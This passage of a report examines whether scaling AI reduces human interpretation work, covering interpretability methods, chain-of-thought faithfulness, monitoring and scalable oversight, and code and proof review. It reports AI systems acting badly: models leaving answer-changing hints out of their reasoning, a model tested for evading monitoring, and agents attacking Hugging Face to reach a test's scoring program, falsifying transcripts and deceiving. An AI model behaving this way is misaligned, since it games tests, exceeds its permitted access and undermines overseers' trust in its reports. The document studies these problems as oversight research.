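Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do. Many began with single units, small parts of the network that respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. They had two reasons to hope that scaling would make units easier to understand. Larger vision models make decisions more like people's on some tests, so they might rely on features that people recognise. They also have more units, so each unit might not have to respond to several unrelated things.

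Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scale makes vision models easier to interpret. They used nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some had learned from about 1 million images and others from 400 million. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. If all nine strongly activating pictures showed dogs' faces, for example, someone would pick the new picture with a dog. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

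People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither more parameters nor more training images helped, and people did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, a model from 2014. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but units in the more accurate models were no easier to understand. The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were extreme cases. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme pictures, people did much worse.

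The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the study can't rule out an effect at much greater scale. It also measured how well people understand single units, which may be the wrong parts to study.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network represents far more concepts than it has units. Many researchers think that it stores each concept as a pattern across many units and that each unit belongs to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these patterns, called features. It takes the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers *x*, and approximates it as a sum of features:

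**x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ**

Each *d* is a feature and each *f*, which is never negative, is how active that feature is. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on the sum of the *f* values:

**(size of error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)**

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes most *f* values to zero, so only a few features are active at any moment. A researcher can label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

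In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the activity of 512 units in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to understand than the units. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers raised that feature's activity, the model wrote that it was the bridge, which showed that the feature influenced the model's output.

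This suggests that researchers can still find understandable parts in large models, but the features they found were incomplete. These accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the loss more directly, using an autoencoder that extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activity with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The features were therefore a lossy compression of the model, as Sarkar had argued explanations must be.

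A person spending one minute on each feature would need about 280 working years to label 34 million features, so researchers use language models to do it. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed a way to score such labels. GPT-4 described what a unit in an older model, GPT-2 XL, responded to, then used only that description to predict the unit's activity on new text. The score measured how closely the predicted activity matched the real activity. Of 307,200 units, only about 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the method worked worse on larger models. Features generally get better labels than single units, but these labels are also AI outputs and could be wrong.

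Features have had mixed results in practical work. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and made research on them a lower priority. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic linked features into diagrams of how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular outputs. The diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said understanding a diagram took a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Checking only whether an output was right was usually much faster.

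### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the "Jacobian lens", a method that needs less computation and works on large models. It lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write, immediately or later.

For each of the model's layers, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activity there would change the activity in the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to put something into words. The result is a grid of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word is

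**word scores = W × J × h**

where *h* is the activity and W is the grid the model itself uses to turn its final activity into words. Unlike an autoencoder, this method doesn't require researchers to train another network or label millions of features.

The researchers call the part of the model's activity that a small number of these word patterns can capture the "J-space". It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activity but strongly affected what the model reported. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the model answered. When they replaced the "soccer" pattern with the "rugby" pattern, the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's representations of concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers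 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. According to Anthropic, Claude still conversed normally when the researchers blocked the J-space, but it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

The lens can also reveal the model's assessments before the model writes them down. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the message. With a safe dose, the words included "safe" and "maximum". Readings like these could reduce the share of outputs that people need to check by helping them choose which ones to review, but they don't establish that the model's assessment is right.

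The readings also need interpretation. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three, and the researchers couldn't make sense of some lists. The lens works one token at a time, so it can miss concepts that need several tokens. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, so the researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect a harmful plan. They studied mostly large models and don't know how the J-space changes with model size. Outsiders can test the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model.

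### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, but it explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one process that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

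Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested faithfulness by changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changed too. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it short and asked for an answer immediately.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
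- They replaced it with dots, in case the model benefited only from extra computation.
- They reworded it, in case the phrasing carried hidden information.

Dots didn't improve accuracy and rewording made little difference, so the model probably wasn't doing useful hidden reasoning. The effects of the first two changes varied greatly between tasks. In the table, a score of 0 means the change never affected the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the written reasoning.

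| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting it short | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer even when its reasoning was altered, which suggests that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. Someone who checked the reasoning would learn little about why the model gave that answer.

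Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks, probably because larger models can answer more questions without working through them in writing. But *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that a model's preference for particular answer options can distort the measure. For example, a weak model that always picks option A will look unfaithful because changing its written reasoning doesn't change its answer. Once the researchers corrected for such preferences, weaker models' high unfaithfulness scores became low, and the corrected scores rose closely with accuracy. The test may therefore mostly measure how easily a model can answer a question without reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a study that found larger models generally more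 faithful, so the effect of size remains unsettled.

### Models trained to reason

Models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, according to the same survey, but they still leave things out. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would see a plausible argument that left out something the answer had depended on.

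*Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined when a model settles on its answer. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and compared it with a monitor that read only the text. They tested R1 and four smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on R1's outputs. On general exam questions, the probe's predictions at the start of the reasoning were more accurate for larger models, although results were similar for the three largest of the four smaller models. The probe's lead over the monitor was also wider in larger models, which suggests that they more often write as if they were still deciding after they have settled on an answer. An early answer doesn't always mean the reasoning is empty, since people often guess first and then check.

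Letting a model reason for longer seems to make it easier to monitor, whereas making it larger seems to make it harder. In "Monitoring Monitorability" (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well an observer could detect behaviour such as cheating from a model's reasoning, and found that longer reasoning generally helped. A small model that reasoned for longer could also match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute overall.

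The newest models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this conclusion largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and considered Astra better aligned overall. It also said that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

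Astra reportedly uses "looped" processing, in which a model runs its activity through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), some outside experts were more concerned that other developers would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

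### Reading the agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had written out their reasoning and sent one another messages, so investigators had an unusually full record of what the agents were trying to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers learned from this record in six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

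They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At Sarkar's assumed rates of two tokens per word and 350 words a minute, a million tokens take about 24 hours to read. Even if each transcript had contained only a million tokens, one person would have needed about 15 years of full-time work to read them all.

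The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and select passages for people to inspect. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers often found hard to understand. Much of the original material was also unclear. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also had to work out when individual actions happened, and in some passages they couldn't tell what an agent meant.

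They also had to infer the agents' motives. Of 100 agents that joined at the attack's peak, the AI analysis classified 97 as wanting access to the program that scored the test, or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. From the wider record, they concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scoring program. The agents already had answers that the program would have accepted, but wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. The researchers could hardly have discovered this belief from the attack alone.

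METR's researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages to their sources and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity because most had small gaps. The researchers were less sure what the agents had tried to hide. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the researchers found were obvious. An automated search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

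The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out. They were less confident in this account than in their accounts of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand, but they thought a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

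## Models that check other models, 2022 to 2026

METR's investigators couldn't read all the Hugging Face transcripts, so AI agents did most of the reading. If this arrangement worked for ordinary outputs, it could reduce human interpretation more than any other effect of scaling. A model that checks other models can improve along with them, while people don't read faster each year. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, and many of these methods give part of the checking to a model.

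### People with an assistant

An early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a flawed model could help people reach answers that neither could reach alone. It used a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then work with the model, without expert help, and researchers compare their answers with the experts' answers.

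Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions in one task and questions about short stories in the other. The stories were around 5,000 words long and take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the time limit was five minutes. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter chatbot in any way they liked.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
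| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and people alone by much more. They did this by asking the model about each option in a fresh conversation to expose contradictions, or by asking it for a quotation from the story and looking it up.

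Only four people's results counted for each task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real users don't. Even so, they became overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. The exam task didn't obviously save labour, since each question took about 11 turns of conversation.

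### A machine critic

A critic is a model that receives a question and an answer and lists problems with the answer. A person then decides which problems are real, but doesn't have to think of what to ask about the answer. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Scale improved critique writing more than summary writing. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the same research found larger models' outputs harder to criticise.

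McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a critic for computer code at OpenAI, called CriticGPT. They trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the contractors rated them.
3. The researchers used the ratings to train the critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method they also used for ChatGPT.

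Inserting bugs created a ground truth, because the person rating a critique knew at least one thing it should have found.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that its critic model caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Raters preferred model-written critiques of this code to human ones more than 80% of the time. But the critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. When reviewers started from the critic's draft and deleted the claims they thought were wrong, the two together caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false claims. Reviewers sometimes made mistakes because they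 believed a problem the critic had invented.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person checked the answer again, and in 24% of these cases the person agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without the critic, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The critic led people to errors they would have missed, but they also had to read the roughly three-quarters of its reports that revealed no serious problem.

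Training for criticism mattered as well as size. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without this training would have needed roughly 30 times the initial training compute to catch as many inserted bugs. The study used short pieces of code and a model that is now old. Developers have since put critics into products. Google's coding agent Jules has had one since August 2025. It reviews every proposed change before Jules finishes, according to Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025) in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*.

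### Debate

A critic working alone has no opponent to challenge the problems it invents. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue with each other. A typical debate works as follows:

1. Each debater gets one of two possible answers to defend.
2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
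4. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

Researchers hope that in a debate, a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument will recognise it once an opponent points it out. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate worked better than consultancy. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging for scaling, since training on human approval may also make models more persuasive when they are wrong. But the judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read, so the debates gave them facts as well as arguments. In a 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested judges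 who could see everything the debaters saw, and the benefits of debate were weak or absent.

Elasky and colleagues tested a version closer to everyday checking. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this judge with one that saw only the solution and the solver's defence of it. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

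| Strong model | Judge | Problems the strong model solves | Problems the judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

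A critic model's lead over its judge in solving problems didn't reliably predict whether it would help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the problems than its judge and made no difference, while Qwen3.5-122B had a smaller lead and helped a lot. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was not clearly better at this, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so a single critique may give most of the benefit of a debate with less computation. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

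The evidence for human judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, and to choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were at most 600 words long, which takes about two minutes to read. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. But 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of people did better, reaching 65.3% with a weighted vote.

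Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the second change could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate before the debate than people were after it. The comparison is unfair to people, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Still, debate may help people more because they know less to begin with. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, model judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, and human judges 70.1%.

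### Models as judges

Most model judges work without a debate. A developer writes instructions and a marking scheme, and the judge reads each output and returns a score or a verdict. The developer then has people mark a sample of the same outputs and compares the results. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers.

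Raw agreement can be misleading. If two judges each approve 90% of outputs at random, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (81% that both approve and 1% that both reject). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A κ of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Recent judge models do best on narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 judges for tasks such as identifying the diagnoses in a model's medical advice. A clinician checked their work and found that at least 95% of the items they identified were correct, and that they had identified at least 96% of the items they should have.

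On some broader tasks, a judge model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a model's response broke a particular rule. Agreement (κ) was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a judge classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disagreed with it. There, κ was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and only 0.54 between two experts. Neither result shows that the verdicts were right, since the experts often applied the same definitions differently.

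Model judges did worse in law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models assessed whether selected passages supported a predicted ruling of the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (κ between 0.2 and 0.4), and they often gave conflicting verdicts on the same document. The sample had only 30 documents. The judges also came from older model families, so stronger models might do better.

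Developers could avoid expert labour by comparing LLM judges with one another. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, acknowledges that this can't establish whether any of the judges is correct. Judges may agree because they are all wrong in the same way.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose a model gets 5% of its outputs wrong and a checker misses 20% of those errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 10 of those go undetected, or 1% of the total. If the two models share blind spots and the checker misses 60% of the errors instead, 30 go undetected, or 3%.

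**errors that slip through = error rate × share the checker misses**

A more accurate model can therefore leave more errors undetected. If 2% of its outputs are wrong and the checker misses 60% of those errors, 1.2% of all outputs contain undetected errors, compared with 1% for the less accurate model with the independent checker.

Shared blind spots also limit what a second checker can add. A second checker that misses 20% of errors independently of the first cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.2%. Checking stopped being worthwhile at 0.85% in Lijo's example, so people could stop reading the outputs that both checkers passed. But if the second checker has the same blind spots as the first, it may catch none of the remaining 30 errors, leaving the rate at 3%.

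Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. They adapted the kappa formula to measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that each get 90 of 100 questions right would be expected to both miss one question if their errors are independent. If they both miss five, their mistakes overlap more than chance would predict. The measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give to each option.

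Researchers compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Choosing a checker from another company may therefore give less protection as models improve.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The judge thus rated the less accurate model higher, and it seems to have accepted many wrong answers from both.

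These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests and models released by early 2025. Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend, because strong models that all gave the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake. Similar models can still check each other to some extent. In three of the pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, a strong model acting as critic helped the judge reject wrong solutions that the same strong model had produced. Checkers that aren't language models, such as automated tests and proof-checking programs, are less likely to share a model's misconceptions.

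### Checking a much stronger model

A company can choose a checker that is weaker than the model it checks, perhaps because it is cheaper or because the company has had longer to test it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the gap between the two. They used Elo scores, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

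**chance that the weaker player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))**

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player about a 9% chance of winning. But a model's skill at checking can differ from its general ability, so the researchers gave each model separate scores for overseeing and being overseen in four games. One of the games was debate, with the judge as overseer.

On the main set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at making judges choose wrongly. This supports the hope that a good judge can cope with stronger debaters. But on another set of questions, more capable judges did little better than less capable ones.

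The researchers estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the general gap was 400 points, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games. But a judge who picks at random in a debate is right half the time, so the judge adds almost nothing at this gap.

A chain of models might let people oversee a model across a larger capability gap. People would check a model slightly stronger than one they already trust, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Each step is easier than one large jump, but all of them have to succeed. If each of three steps independently works 90% of the time, the chain works about 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps helped in games that favoured the overseer but could be counterproductive in others. Their 51.7% figure for debate already assumes the best number of steps. These estimates depend on simplified games and on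 straight lines fitted to the scores of older models.

A company could avoid the gap by using a checker as strong as the model. But if Goel's trend continues, that checker would also share more of the model's mistakes. How much human work scaling can save here depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured both on the same everyday task.

### What is left for people

People still have to set the standard that a judge model applies. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on updating large language models, explains that developers test judges against experts' labels. These labels are expensive, and they are useless as a standard if the experts contradict each other. The report recommends checking the written guidelines for weaknesses before experts start labelling. The work of setting a standard doesn't grow with the number of outputs, but people have to do it again when the task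 changes.

Researchers also have to check a sample of the judge model's verdicts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, sets out a protocol for this. Two experts independently label 60 records of agents' work, including every type of outcome, and cite the evidence for each label. A third expert settles disagreements, and the researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the final labels.

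A sample of 60 cases can reveal a bad judge but is too small to establish that a judge is very good. If a random sample of 60 approved outputs contained no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below Lijo's 0.85% would take 352 outputs without an error, or about 59 hours of work for one reviewer at 10 minutes each. But the required sample is the same size whether the judge has approved 10,000 outputs or 10 million. Sampling can therefore keep human work from growing with the number of outputs, which makes it one of the best arguments that scaling can reduce the need for human interpretation. It saves less work if the company often changes its model or judge, because each new combination needs a new sample.

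People also have to settle disputes. A company could use two models as judges and send a person only the outputs on which they disagree. This would save a great deal of reading, but it would miss any error that both models miss, so the company would still need to sample the outputs on which they agree. The people affected by a decision may dispute it too. If an applicant contests a refused loan, the lender can't settle the matter by showing that its two models agreed.

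## Code, mathematics and research produced faster than people can review them, 2024 to 2026

AI reduced the amount of reading in Swedish breast screening partly because the number of mammograms stayed the same. The number of programs, proofs and papers that people can produce with AI isn't fixed, so the total time needed to interpret them can rise even if each one takes less. Software companies are a good place to study this effect because they usually record every code change and colleagues' comments on it.

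### One company's review load

A programmer usually proposes a change to shared code in a "pull request", which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the main version. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year.

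At one company, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company kept up mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. People commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after.

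These shares fell while the volume tripled, so the totals look different. The table applies the shares to the growth in volume.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The total amount of written human review rose by about two-thirds, even though a smaller share of changes received it, because the number of changes grew so much. The number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The workload formula also requires the time people spent reading, which the company did not record, so the calculation can't be completed. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which gave reviewers more to read each time.

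### Whether the missing reviews were needed

He and colleagues found that the share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. That share should have risen if the missing reviews would have caught many serious mistakes. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

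This is weak evidence that many of the missing reviews weren't needed to keep the code working. Developers may have used AI for safer changes, and some faults take months to appear. Reversals also became a smaller share partly because there were so many more pull requests. AI reviewers had read most of the code, so the result doesn't show that the code needed no checking.

Code review is also meant to teach colleagues how the code works, which these measures do not capture. Without it, a company can end up with the kind of program Weizenbaum warned about, one that works but that nobody dares to change.

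He and colleagues studied one company with almost ideal conditions for AI, including unlimited use of the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable use and 46% for the others. The fall in the second group could mean that reviewers had less time for everyone's code, or that much of the group's code also involved undetected AI use.

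Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from developers with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. When people wrote code without AI, developers with little stake got more scrutiny than core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Pull requests from all five agents merged faster than human ones, possibly because agents' changes are narrower in scope.

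All these figures describe how much review people did. To find out how much review was needed, someone would have to check changes that nobody read, in an audit like the one Lijo proposed.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents also edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and many ask for permission first. Anthropic reported in "Claude Code Auto Mode" (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. The high rate suggests that people approve requests without reading them, but it doesn't prove this, because someone who read every request carefully would also approve 93% if that share were harmless.

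Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. In "Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice" (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This takes less time per action and may be sensible if most actions are harmless and easy to undo, but Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of watching. Experience may not explain the change, since people who use the agent 750 times may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. The data also come from the company that sells the agent.

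### Tests instead of reading

Programmers can check code without reading it by running tests. In "Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes" (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer's processor. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines, and their compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

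Compilers suit this method unusually well because programmers have built large collections of tests for them over decades, and Carlini could compare the new compiler's results with those of an established one. Companies writing new software rarely have a finished version to compare it with. Good tests can replace much of the work of reading code, but someone still has to work out what the tests should require.

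### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a stricter test than software, because a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof. But most mathematicians don't write proofs in that form, and checking an ordinary proof takes an expert. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after other mathematicians examined it.

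The scale of AI-generated mathematics grew in the autumn. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all generated by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

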